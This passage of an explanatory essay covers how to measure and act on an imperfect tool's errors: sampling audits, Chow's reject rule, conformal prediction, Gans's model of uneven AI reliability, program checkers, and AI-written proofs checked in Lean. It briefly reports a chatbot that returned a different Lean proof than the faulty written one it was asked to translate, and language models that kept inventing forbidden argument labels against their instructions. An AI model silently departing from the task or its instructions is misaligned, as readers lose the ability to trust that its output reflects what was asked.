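The check can also be wrong. If the clerk made mistakes on 2% of names, independently of the matcher, the two would disagree on about 7% of names, even though the matcher's true error rate is 5%. NIST has the same problem on a larger scale. Grother notes that in a test with 12 million police photographs, some people appeared under two identities, so when the software correctly matched two pictures of such a person, the test counted an error.

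### Rules that are almost always right

A tool can have an excellent record and still be useless. A security guard who ignores every noise at night because it is almost always the wind is right 99.9% of the time. But the building is no safer than it would be without a guard, because the guard also ignores the one noise in a thousand that comes from a burglar, the kind of noise a guard is there to catch.

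Suppose 10 of the 10,000 suppliers are fraudulent. A program that labels every supplier genuine is right 99.9% of the time and catches no fraud. Another program flags 109 suppliers, of which 9 are fraudulent and 100 are genuine. It makes 101 errors, counting the fraudulent supplier it missed, so it is right only 99.0% of the time. But if it takes 5 minutes to look into each flagged supplier, the company can stop nine frauds in about nine hours. If the company chose the program with the lower average error rate, it would get the one that catches no fraud.

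Judging people by their records can even drive out those who do the job properly. Suppose an island has a volcano with a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. An adviser who always predicts that it won't erupt has a 90% chance of a perfect record over a century and a 61% chance over five centuries. An adviser who looks for warning signs will sometimes raise a false alarm. If the island's ruler promotes whoever has the better record, eventually the only advisers left will be those who never predict an eruption. Asking for a second opinion won't help, because they all follow the same rule.

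One remedy is to compare a tool with the simplest rule that needs no information about the case. The fraud program that approves everyone is itself such a rule, so it does no better. The matcher easily does better, since always returning the same company would be wrong for almost every name. Another remedy is to count missed cases and false alarms separately, as NIST does with missed and false matches, and weigh each by the harm it causes.

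The objection therefore applies only to track records that report an average. But the relevant record may then cover very few cases. If only 10 suppliers on the list are fraudulent, a random sample of 300 has about a 74% chance of including none of them.

### Measuring a record

When the company has the clerk match a sample by hand to measure the matcher's error rate, it has to choose the names at random, because the errors that happen to come to light are a poor guide. For example, the Federation of American Scientists counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States, as of March 2026, that involved a false face match. Nobody can turn that count into an error rate without knowing how many searches the police made and how many false matches never became public. The names should also come from the work the company needs to do, since users may encounter a tool's weak spots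 more often than a general test would suggest, as in Gans's example of the bridge.

Suppose the clerk matches 300 names and finds 15 errors. The measured rate is 5%, but another sample would give a slightly different figure. If the true rate is p and the sample contains n names, the typical deviation is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is about 1.3 percentage points. The true rate is probably within two such deviations of the measured rate. A more exact calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 8%.

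If the clerk finds no errors, the matcher's true error rate could still be above zero. With an error rate of p, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 names is (1 − p)^300. This falls below 5% once p is above 1%, so the company can be fairly confident that the rate is less than about 1%.

A sample of 300 names is about as informative for a list of a million as for a list of 10,000, but halving the uncertainty takes a sample four times as large. The audit takes the clerk 25 hours, but correcting the 15 errors saves 7.5 hours later. The company would need a new audit if the supplier changed the matching software or if the mix of names changed.

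The same sample gives much less information about hard names, because it contains only about 30 of them. While matching the names by hand, the clerk can note which ones were hard, for example because several companies share the name. A typical result would be:

| Names in the sample | Number | Errors | Measured error rate | Likely range of the true rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All names | 300 | 15 | 5% | 3% to 8% |
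| Easy names | 270 | 3 | 1% | 0.2% to 3% |
| Hard names | 30 | 12 | 40% | 23% to 59% |

The company now knows the error rate for hard names only to within about 18 percentage points. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take about 370 hard names. If the company can't pick them out beforehand, it would have to sample about 3,700 names to find that many, and the clerk would need 310 hours. The police test of face recognition had the same problem with its smaller groups.

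Even a rough figure can be enough to decide. The whole range for hard names is above the 17% at which the clerk's time pays off, and the whole range for easy names is below it. The company should therefore give hard names to the clerk, if it can recognise them, and accept the matcher's answers for the rest.

Measuring error rates by class stops working as the classes get narrower. Suppose a supplier has a hard name and is based abroad, and only 1% of the names on the list fit this description. The sample would contain about three of them. Even if the matcher got all three right, the true error rate for the class could still be as high as 63%. The class describes the supplier better than "hard names" does, but the audit can't show whether its error rate is above or below 17%.

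## The case for using the tool only where it is confident

The audit suggested accepting the matcher's answers for easy names and giving hard names to the clerk. Some people would use every such tool this way. They think a tool's average error rate matters less than knowing when to abstain, which means handling a case another way, either without giving it to the tool or after discarding the tool's answer.

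The two matchers in the registry example show why. If the company accepts every answer, errors take up 15,000 minutes with either matcher, but the first makes most of its errors on hard names, while the second is equally reliable on hard and easy ones. Suppose the company can recognise all 1,000 hard names and gives them to the clerk, who needs 5,000 minutes. The first matcher then makes 90 errors on the easy names, which take up 2,700 minutes, so the total falls to 7,700. With the second matcher, the clerk would spend the same 5,000 minutes preventing 50 errors that would have taken up only 1,500.

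If the first matcher got every hard name wrong, its average error rate would be 10.9%, but the total would still be 7,700 minutes. Bryan and Gans (2026) similarly conclude in *Training AI for When Humans Will Use It* that training a tool for the highest overall accuracy is generally not the best choice for developers, because people combine its predictions with their own checks and other sources.

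### Chow's rule

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for a program that may decline to classify an input. Suppose a wrong answer costs L, and handling the case another way costs c. For inputs of kind x, accepting the tool's answer costs e(x) · L on average, and abstaining costs c. Accepting is therefore cheaper when

e(x) · L < c, or e(x) < c/L.

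The choice for one kind of input doesn't affect the cost of any other, so choosing the cheaper option for each kind gives the lowest total cost. In the registry example, c/L is the 17% cut-off already applied to the audit.

The losses from a wrong answer and from abstaining can vary between inputs. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of the rule in which the loss from abstaining varies from case to case. For example, if a hard name took the clerk 15 minutes, the cut-off for hard names would be 50%. The company should then accept the matcher's answers for them, even though 41% are wrong, because accepting an answer loses 12.3 minutes on average, which is less than the clerk's 15. The clerk's own mistakes also raise the cut-off. If 2% of the clerk's matches were wrong, an easy name would take 5.6 minutes by hand, including the average time lost to mistakes, and the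 cut-off would be about 19%.

To use the rule, the company only has to know whether each name's chance of error is above or below 17%. A name with a 1% chance of error gets the same treatment as one with a 15% chance. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses this fact to train programs that learn when to abstain without estimating the probabilities.

*The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that Chow's rule assumes complete knowledge of the probabilities, which people rarely have. It cites work by Fumera and colleagues, who showed that the rule performs badly when the estimates are far off and proposed a separate threshold for each category the program can assign. For instance, a program that labels suppliers "genuine" or "fraudulent" might need a stricter threshold for "genuine" if its scores for that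 label tend to be too high.

### Choosing a threshold

Many matchers return a confidence score with each answer, and a user can accept only the answers that score above a threshold. The answer rate, which the technical literature calls "coverage", is the share of inputs for which the user accepts the tool's answer. Lowering the threshold raises the answer rate but usually also raises the error rate among accepted answers.

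Suppose the first matcher gives each answer a score out of 100, and the company has measured the error rate in five bands of scores. The last three columns show what happens if the company accepts every answer in that band or higher and gives the rest to the clerk.

| Score | Names | Errors | Error rate in band | Answer rate | Error rate of accepted answers | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
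| 90 and over | 6,000 | 30 | 0.5% | 60% | 0.5% | 20,900 |
| 80 to 89 | 2,500 | 50 | 2% | 85% | 0.9% | 9,900 |
| 70 to 79 | 800 | 80 | 10% | 93% | 1.7% | 8,300 |
| 60 to 69 | 400 | 140 | 35% | 97% | 3.1% | 10,500 |
| Below 60 | 300 | 200 | 67% | 100% | 5.0% | 15,000 |

The best threshold is 70 under Chow's rule, because the 17% cut-off falls between the bands with error rates of 10% and 35%. Each band has to be compared with the cut-off separately. The overall error rate is only 5% even if the company accepts every answer, so using that average would justify accepting everything, although the lowest two bands cost far more than the clerk would.

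Sometimes the harm of a wrong answer is hard to compare with the work of checking, as when a police force has to weigh wrongful arrests against officers' time. The force could instead set a maximum error rate for the answers it accepts, and accept as many as that rate allows. Another option is to fix the answer rate. If the clerk had only 25 hours, for example, the company could set aside no more than 300 names and would have to accept the other 97%.

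Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that all three approaches lead to the same kind of rule, which accepts the inputs with the lowest local error rates, up to some threshold. Otherwise the user could swap a riskier accepted input for a safer rejected one and make fewer errors at the same answer rate. The approaches differ only in where they set the threshold and how they treat inputs exactly on it. For example, to get an error rate of exactly 1%, the company would accept the top two bands and about 55 randomly chosen names from the third. This would cost more than using the threshold of 70, so choosing a round target can be expensive when the costs are known.

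Franc and colleagues also show that a score only needs to rank inputs by their error rates. It doesn't have to be a probability, because the user can find the right threshold by checking a sample. Discrimination is how well scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Scores are calibrated if they match how often answers are right, so that answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Subtracting 10 points from every score would spoil the calibration but not change the discrimination.

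With calibrated scores, a user can apply the 17% cut-off directly and estimate the error rate without knowing any right answers. If the accepted answers have an average confidence of 98%, about 2% of them should be wrong. Chow proved a version of this, in which the error rate can be calculated from the share of inputs the program rejects at each threshold.

Keinosuke Fukunaga and David Kessell developed the idea in a 1972 paper, reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). They showed that averaging the true local error rates gives a more precise estimate than counting errors in a sample of the same size. With 300 supplier names, the estimate would typically be off by about 0.7 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for counting. But when they estimated the probabilities from a limited sample, as a real user must, the method underestimated the error rate. A company that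 relied only on the matcher's scores could underestimate its error rate in the same way.

### What an imperfect flag is worth

The total of 7,700 minutes is based on a flag that marks every hard name and no easy ones. If the flag instead marks half the hard names and a tenth of the easy ones, the clerk gets 500 hard names and 900 easy ones, which take 7,000 minutes. The matcher makes 81 errors on the remaining 8,100 easy names and 205 on the remaining 500 hard ones. These 286 errors add 8,580 minutes.

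| Method | Names for the clerk | Errors | Error rate of accepted answers | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk matches everything | 10,000 | 0 | – | 50,000 |
| Accept every answer | 0 | 500 | 5.0% | 15,000 |
| Perfect flag | 1,000 | 90 | 1.0% | 7,700 |
| Poor flag | 1,400 | 286 | 3.3% | 15,580 |

The poor flag prevents 214 of the 500 errors, yet the company would be better off without it. Giving a hard name to the clerk saves 12.3 − 5 = 7.3 minutes on average, while giving the clerk an easy name wastes 5 − 0.3 = 4.7 minutes. Easy names are nine times as common, so even a small share of them uses up a lot of the clerk's time. If a flag marks a share h of the hard names and a share f of the easy ones, it saves

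7,300h − 42,300f minutes.

The flag saves time only if it marks hard names at more than about 5.8 times the rate at which it marks easy ones. The poor flag's ratio is 5, so it does not save time. If it marked 5% of the easy names instead of 10%, it would save 1,535 minutes.

Chow's rule gives the same result without the formula. The matcher gets 214 of the 1,400 flagged names wrong, or 15.3%. This is below the 17% cut-off, so the company should accept the matcher's answers for these names too. The company can therefore test any flag by having the clerk match a random sample of flagged names, without defining which names are "hard".

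A flag that is useless for one job may be valuable for another. If an error wasted 60 minutes, the cut-off would be 8.3%, and the poor flag would reduce the total from 30,000 minutes to 24,160. Experiments would have to show whether real confidence scores are good enough to provide a useful flag.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses almost any score to produce a set of possible answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) traces one version, split conformal prediction, to Papadopoulos and colleagues in 2002. This version uses one part of the data to build the matcher and another part to set a cut-off.

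The clerk's audit of 300 randomly chosen names can serve as the second part, provided that nobody used them to build the matcher. For a guarantee of 95%, the company would take these steps:

1. Choose a score that measures how badly a company fits a supplier name, such as 1 minus the matcher's similarity score.
2. For each of the 300 names, calculate the score of the company that the clerk found to be right.
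3. Sort these 300 scores from lowest to highest, and multiply 0.95 by 301. The result is 285.95, which rounds up to 286, so the 286th score is the cut-off.
4. For a new name, list every company in the registry whose score is at or below the cut-off.

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, prove that the list has at least a 95% chance of containing the right company if the new name comes from the same random draw as the 300. In that case, when all 301 scores are ranked, the score of the new name's right company is equally likely to be in any place. The list includes that company if its score is in one of the first 286 places, and 286/301 is just over 95%.

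The guarantee holds for any matcher and any score, but a bad matcher may produce lists too long to be useful. The choice of score therefore matters a great deal in practice, as Angelopoulos and colleagues emphasise. With fewer than 19 audited names, a 95% guarantee would require listing the whole registry.

A business could accept the answer when the list contains one company, and ask the clerk when it contains several or none. But the 95% applies to all the lists together, so the lists with only one company may be wrong more than 5% of the time.

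The guarantee holds only on average over inputs. The matcher's single answers already meet such a 95% guarantee, although they are right for only 59% of hard names. A conformal method could be just as uneven and still meet the guarantee. The 95% is also an average over the samples the company might have drawn. For any one sample of 300 names, the actual rate will typically be within about 1.3 percentage points of 95%.

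The guarantee also requires the old and new names to be "exchangeable", meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Random draws from one supplier list meet this condition. If next year's suppliers included a larger share of hard names, the guarantee would no longer apply.

If the company can recognise hard names in advance, it can repeat the procedure for each group and get a 95% guarantee for each. The audit included only 30 hard names, so their cut-off would be the highest of the 30 scores, and their lists would probably be long. The company can't keep dividing names into ever smaller groups, because no method can give a useful guarantee for each individual input without further assumptions.

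### Gans's model of uneven reliability

Chow's rule takes the local error rates as given. Gans asks how they might arise and how much a user gains by knowing them. The Irish Times' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (2026) quotes him as saying, "The jaggedness of AI means that the problems can come from anywhere."

The model behind the bridge example places all possible tasks on a line, with similar tasks close together. The tool "knows" the right answer, which is a number, at certain points. In between, the right answer drifts up and down at random (mathematicians call this Brownian motion), and the tool estimates it by drawing a straight line between the two nearest known points. If the gap between these points has length X, the expected squared error at a distance d from one end is

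v = d(X − d)/X.

In a gap of length X between two known points, the tool's error is zero at either end, rises to X/4 in the middle, and averages X/6. An answer with error v is worth 1 − v/q to the user, where q is the error at which an answer becomes worthless. Higher stakes mean a lower q. Not using the tool is worth 0.

On the bridge, with spans of 2 and 8 metres, a walker who tolerates an average span of up to 6 metres has a q of 1. Someone who uses the tool for every task faces an average span of 6.8 metres and loses 0.13 per task. Someone who can see the pylons and uses the same tool only on the short spans gains an average of 0.13 per task, counting the tasks done without it.

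The average span is 5 metres, but the span underfoot averages 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this difference the inspection paradox. The span underfoot is on average 1 + CV² times the mean span, where CV is the standard deviation of the spans divided by their mean. On the bridge, the standard deviation is 3 metres, so CV is 0.6 and the ratio is 1.36.

Gans's main version of the model scatters the known points at random, with an average of λ points per unit of length. The average gap is then 1/λ, but the gap around a random task averages 2/λ, and the average error is 1/(3λ). A "blind" user, who can't see where the tool is reliable, should therefore use it only if q is at least 1/(3λ). Gans defines R as the tolerated error q divided by the average error, so the blind-use threshold is R = 1. The formulas give the following values, where 1 is the value of an answer with no error:

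| R | Value to a blind user | Value to a user who sees local reliability | Share of tasks for which the second user uses the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 (doesn't use it) | 0.18 | 35% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.34 | 61% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 88% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 99% |

Knowing how reliable a tool is on a particular task helps most when the tool is almost good enough to use blindly. A tool that is too unreliable to use blindly is still somewhat useful to a user who can see which tasks lie close to known points. This information makes almost no difference for a very reliable tool.

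Gans also considers a user who gets only a noisy signal of local reliability. The benefit shrinks as the noise grows, but the signal never leaves the user worse off, because this user knows how noisy it is and ignores it when it isn't informative enough. The company in the registry example loses 580 minutes by using the poor flag only if it acts on the flag without checking how often flagged answers are wrong.

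#### Why scale doesn't even out the errors

In the model, a larger or better-trained tool has more known points, and the added points also fall at random. Doubling their density, λ, halves the average error but leaves the gaps between them as uneven as before.

A developer could do better by choosing where to add pylons. One in the middle of an 8-metre span reduces the average error 16 times as much as one in the middle of a 2-metre span. But either would improve the developer's score equally on a test that counts each span once, whatever its length. Developers' methods may also work better in some areas than others. The Irish Times reports that reinforcement learning, in which a model works through many problems and learns which methods succeed, works well for mathematics and programming, where it is clear which answers are right, but less well for creative writing or philosophy.

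#### Which results depend on the assumptions

The values in the table and the exact form of the blind-use threshold depend on the random scatter of known points and the Brownian motion between them. The factor of 2 in the inspection paradox also comes from the random scatter. Other patterns of gaps give other factors, and evenly spaced points give no paradox. Scaling up leaves the gaps as uneven as before only if the new points don't change their relative sizes, so targeted training could make the gaps more even.

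The benefit of knowing how reliable the tool is on each task is much more general. Whatever causes the errors, a user who can refuse tasks on which the tool is unreliable never does worse than one who must take every task, as long as getting this information takes no money or effort.

The inspection paradox also depends on tasks arriving evenly along the line, but people may mostly ask about common subjects, where the tool has the most known points. In a later version of the paper, *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), Gans states more generally that an organisation does worse than the test result exactly when it uses the tool most for the tasks the tool handles worst. Gans therefore recommends that providers publish results for each category of task, so that organisations can weight them by their own use.

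#### Learning where the tool is reliable

Users can rarely see the pylons, so they have to learn where the tool works by checking its answers. Gans models this as drawing a map. Users learn from each check something about how reliable the tool is on that task and on similar ones. In this part of the model, tasks can differ along many dimensions instead of just one.

Gans considers a user who always checks the task whose reliability is most uncertain, and derives an upper limit on how uncertain that user remains about the least-known part of the map. How quickly the limit falls with more checks depends on how smoothly reliability varies and how many ways the tasks can differ. For one kind of rough map, halving the limit takes about four times as many checks if tasks differ in one way, but about a thousand times as many if they differ in nine. A company that uses a tool for one narrow job,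 with inputs in a standard format, could therefore learn the tool's weak spots fairly quickly, while someone who asks a chatbot about everything may never learn them.

Gans calls this result a speed limit, but it shows how fast careful testing is sure to work and doesn't rule out faster learning. Many users will learn more slowly than the result suggests, because testing the most uncertain tasks first may mean trying the tool where a mistake has serious consequences.

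Cautious users can also miss out on improvements to the tool. If they use it only where they already trust it, they learn nothing about how it performs on other tasks. A new version might handle those tasks well, but they would never find out. Gans calls this the abstention trap.

The clerk already matches the hard names by hand, so the registry company can, at little cost, run the matcher on them too and compare the answers. If a new version got only 10% of the hard names wrong, the comparison would soon show that the error rate had fallen below the 17% cut-off, and the company could stop sending those names to the clerk.

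## The case for checking the answers

Using the matcher only on easy names requires some way to recognise them. Someone who can check answers quickly doesn't need to recognise easy names or know the tool's error rate. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, quoted in Willison (2025), argues that AI helps despite its errors if verifying its output is faster than doing the work. For example, finding a product that meets a list of specifications may take a long search, but comparing one product with the list is quick.

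### Program checking

Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, gave this idea a precise form. Suppose a program is meant to calculate some function and has returned an answer for the input x. A checker is a second program that examines this one answer. It has to meet two conditions:

- If the first program is right on every input, the checker accepts the answer with high probability.
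- If the answer for x is wrong, the checker rejects it with high probability.

"High" means at least 1 − 1/2^k, where the user chooses k. The checker may run the program on other inputs, but its own work must take much less time than the program does, or the user might as well redo the calculation. A research proposal listed on Grantome calls this kind of checking a "healthy compromise" between proving a program correct and testing it.

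One of Blum and Kannan's examples is a program that decides whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their points. Suppose it reports that networks G and H are different. The checker picks one of the two by tossing a coin, renames its points at random, and asks the program whether the result is the same as G. If G and H are different, a correct program's reply will always match the coin toss. If they are the same, the renamed network contains no clue about which one the checker picked, so the reply matches the toss only half the time. After k rounds, the checker has a 1/2^k chance of missing a wrong report, even though it cannot solve the problem itself.

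### Freivalds' test of a matrix product

The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds described a simpler checker in the 1970s. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns takes n³ multiplications by the usual method. If a program returns C as the product of A and B, the test has four steps:

1. Choose a column r of n numbers, each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
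2. Multiply B by r, and then A by the result, to get A(Br).
3. Multiply C by r to get Cr.
4. Reject C if A(Br) and Cr differ.

Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the program's answer, C, has 51 instead of 50. If r is (1, 1), then Br is (11, 15) and A(Br) is (41, 93), while Cr is (41, 94), so the test rejects C. If r is (1, 0), both results are (19, 43) and the test misses the mistake. The test catches this mistake whenever the second number in r is 1, which is half the time.

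Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d in some row i and column j. Entry i of Dr is then s + d · r_j, where the sum s doesn't depend on r_j, the jth number in r. This entry equals s if r_j is 0 and s + d if r_j is 1. These can't both be zero, so at least one value of r_j reveals the mistake, whatever the other numbers in r are. A wrong product therefore passes one trial with probability at most 1/2, and k independent trials with probability at most 1/2^k.

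Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns takes a billion steps, and one trial of the check takes about 3 million. Twenty trials take 6% as long as the multiplication and miss a wrong product less than once in a million times.

This bound holds for every wrong product, so even a program that is usually wrong will rarely mislead its user, though it will waste their time. If the program were wrong nine times out of ten, fewer than 1 in 100,000 of the products that passed twenty trials would be wrong. As with the Miller–Rabin test, the random numbers have to be new each time, because anyone who knew r in advance could construct a wrong product that passes.

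### AI-written proofs checked in Lean

Mathematicians now use this approach on a large scale. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively down to the rules of logic, usually by computer. Writing one used to be very slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took some 20 years of human work and has about 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days.

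*Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describes the Lean system as a small trusted program, the kernel, that checks proofs from untrusted sources. Nobody has to trust an AI that writes a proof, because the AI can fail thousands of times without doing harm as long as the kernel rejects the failures.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions or partial results for 372 open problems. The model had attempted about 4,000, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). A model with such a low success rate can still be used if readers can tell which proofs are right. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that around 45% of the papers have at least some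 Lean code. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promises more Lean proofs as it obtains them. For the other papers, readers have to check the arguments themselves.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three came with Lean code, but because one mistake caused all three withdrawals, this is weak evidence that the papers with code are better. A stronger reason to trust those papers is that Lean's kernel rejects a proof with a sign error in any step the proof depends on. Another 14 papers needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in research mathematics.

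### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

A formal statement, like a program's specification, may not mean what its readers think. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean that looks right: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

That mistake would soon be noticed, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately misstated Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. The misstated version in effect required only that p + q − n be 0 for some primes p and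 q, so the primes 3 and 3 work for every even n from 6 upwards. All six checkers accepted the proof, although 3 + 3 did not equal n for 999,997 of the 999,998 even numbers that Karazoupis tried.

A reader who knows Lean can often compare a statement with the original in a few minutes. The statement of OpenAI's theorem on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, for instance, is nine lines long and uses a definition from Lean's standard library. Other statements are much harder to check. Xena reports that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond that library. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, and its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Xena's author hadn't met anyone who had carefully checked the most intricate of these definitions, and thought the strongest evidence that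 they were right was that the proof exists. This makes sense for a classification, since leaving out or garbling one of the groups would probably make the theorem false, but it would not help with the misstated Goldbach conjecture.

Sometimes the formal statement is correct but covers less than the paper. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, Xena found about 38 for which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code covers the conjecture.

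Even when the formal proof is of the right theorem, it may differ from the written proof. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked the chatbot for the same argument in Lean, it returned a correct proof with the right factors. Lean's check therefore showed that the theorem was true, but not that the written proof was sound.

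Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up. In one estimate, the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five and is therefore weaker. They don't claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. The differences matter mainly to mathematicians who want to learn from the written argument or reuse one of its steps.

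### Errors in the checker

The bug that let Lean's kernel accept false proofs became known in July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. The false proof also passed the second checker, nanoda. But de Moura (2026) points out in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported the kernel's, so the current version of nanoda would have caught the false proof.

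Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, concluded that independent checkers add little, and knew of no case of one catching an error that a kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI search had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them. Although these mistakes were found by deliberately searching for bugs, they show that two checkers written by different people can have different weaknesses.

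By October Lean came with four additional kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved it consistent under close human supervision. A translation into another programming language guards against faults in Lean's own compiler. In November, mathematicians used con-leche to recheck the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, as its creator, Breitner, recounts in *Riemann con leche* (2026). Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without being told to. After these repairs, a wrong or incomplete statement seems a more likely problem than a false proof that every kernel accepts.

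### How well different tasks can be checked

Few tasks have a checker as good as Lean's kernel. They can be arranged roughly by how much a check establishes:

| Kind of check | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | A matrix product, or a proof of a given formal statement | The specification is wrong, or the checker has a fault |
| Partial | A program that passes its tests | The program fails on inputs nobody tested |
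| Recognisable on sight | A recommendation from a wine list | The person looking misses something |
| Only by redoing the work | A claim that no relevant document exists | The second attempt misses the same thing |

Freivalds' test and software tests both use samples, but they give very different assurances. Every wrong matrix product fails at least half of all possible trials, while a faulty program may fail on only a tiny share of inputs. If that share is s, the program passes m random tests with probability (1 − s)^m. A program that fails on 1 input in 100 has a 37% chance of passing 100 tests, and one that fails on 1 in 10,000 has a 99% chance. As Dijkstra complained, the tests reveal common faults but miss rare ones.

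Some partial checks cover only the form of an answer. Snover, in *LLM Models Are Bullshit Engines*, describes a system in which language models debate each other using fifteen permitted kinds of argument. The models kept inventing new kinds, even when their instructions forbade it. Snover recommends treating a model's output like anything a stranger types into a web form, and added a program that compares each argument's label with the permitted list. The program replaces an unlisted label with the most similar permitted one, or prompts the model again if none is similar enough. This guarantees a permitted label, but the label may still be wrong, and a poor substitution can hide an error that would otherwise have been obvious.

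People can judge some answers on sight, such as a wine recommendation. *Trusting AI*, a post on Seth's Blog, suggests photographing the wine list and asking a model to recommend a good-value bottle and explain its choice. The diner can see whether the bottle is on the list and what it costs, and a bad choice does little harm. Finding out how often people overlook errors in plausible-looking answers takes experiments.

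For some questions, only a positive answer is easy to check. If a tool finds a document that settles a legal question, a lawyer can read it. If the tool reports that no such document exists, the lawyer has to search again. Similarly, a clerk can confirm that a supplier belongs to a company by finding the company's registration number on an invoice, but has to look through every plausible registry entry to confirm that a supplier isn't listed.

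What the tool returns also matters. If a program reports only that a 500-digit number is composite, the user has little evidence for the answer, but if it also returns two factors, the user can confirm the answer by multiplying them. People can often ask for this kind of evidence, such as a quotation with its page number, or a supplier's registration number along with its match. More work can also turn a partial check into a complete one. For example, de Moura (2026) recounts in *Lean* that the Lean version of zlib had only passed its tests before AI proved it correct.

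### Agreement between several tools

When no good check is available, people often ask a second tool, or take a vote among several. Suppose three matchers each get 5% of names wrong, with the same risk on every name, and their errors are independent. The probability that two or more are wrong is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7%.

Real matchers get some names wrong more often than others. Suppose all three, like the first matcher in the registry example, get 1% of easy names and 41% of hard names wrong, and their errors on any given name are still independent. Two or more are then wrong on 0.03% of easy names and 36.6% of hard ones. Since a tenth of the names are hard, two or more are wrong on 3.7% of all names, five times the first figure, because all three fail mostly on the hard names.

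| Three tools that each err on 5% of names | Two or more wrong | All three wrong | Some right, some wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same risk on every name, independent errors | 0.7% | 0.01% | 14.3% |
| Easy and hard names, independent errors on each name | 3.7% | 0.7% | 9.9% |
| Identical errors | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0% |

A vote can even raise the error rate. If each of the three tools gets a certain kind of name wrong 60% of the time, two or more of them are wrong 65% of the time.

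Disagreement among the tools may be more useful than their vote. In the second row of the table, the company could accept an answer only if all three tools agree and send the other names, about 990, to the clerk. Even if the tools always give the same answer when all three are wrong, only about 70 errors would get through, and the total would be roughly 7,000 minutes. Accepting a single tool's answers would take 15,000 minutes, and even using the perfect flag for hard names would take 7,700. But if the tools made identical errors, they would never disagree, and the company would gain nothing.

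Statisticians measure this overlap by the correlation ρ between the tools' errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. In the second row, ρ is about 0.30, though the tools have nothing in common except that they find the same names hard. *Hidden Clones* (2026) uses a standard formula for the number of independent votes that n correlated ones are worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

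With ρ = 0.30, three tools count as 1.9 independent votes, fifteen count as 2.9, and adding more never raises the total above about 3.3. The formula is only a rough guide to how often the majority is wrong. But even with fifteen of these matchers, the majority would be wrong on 24% of hard names, or 2.4% of all names.

### Correlated errors in language models

Language models' errors overlap more than this example assumes, because models often give the same wrong answer as well as failing on the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second collection, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

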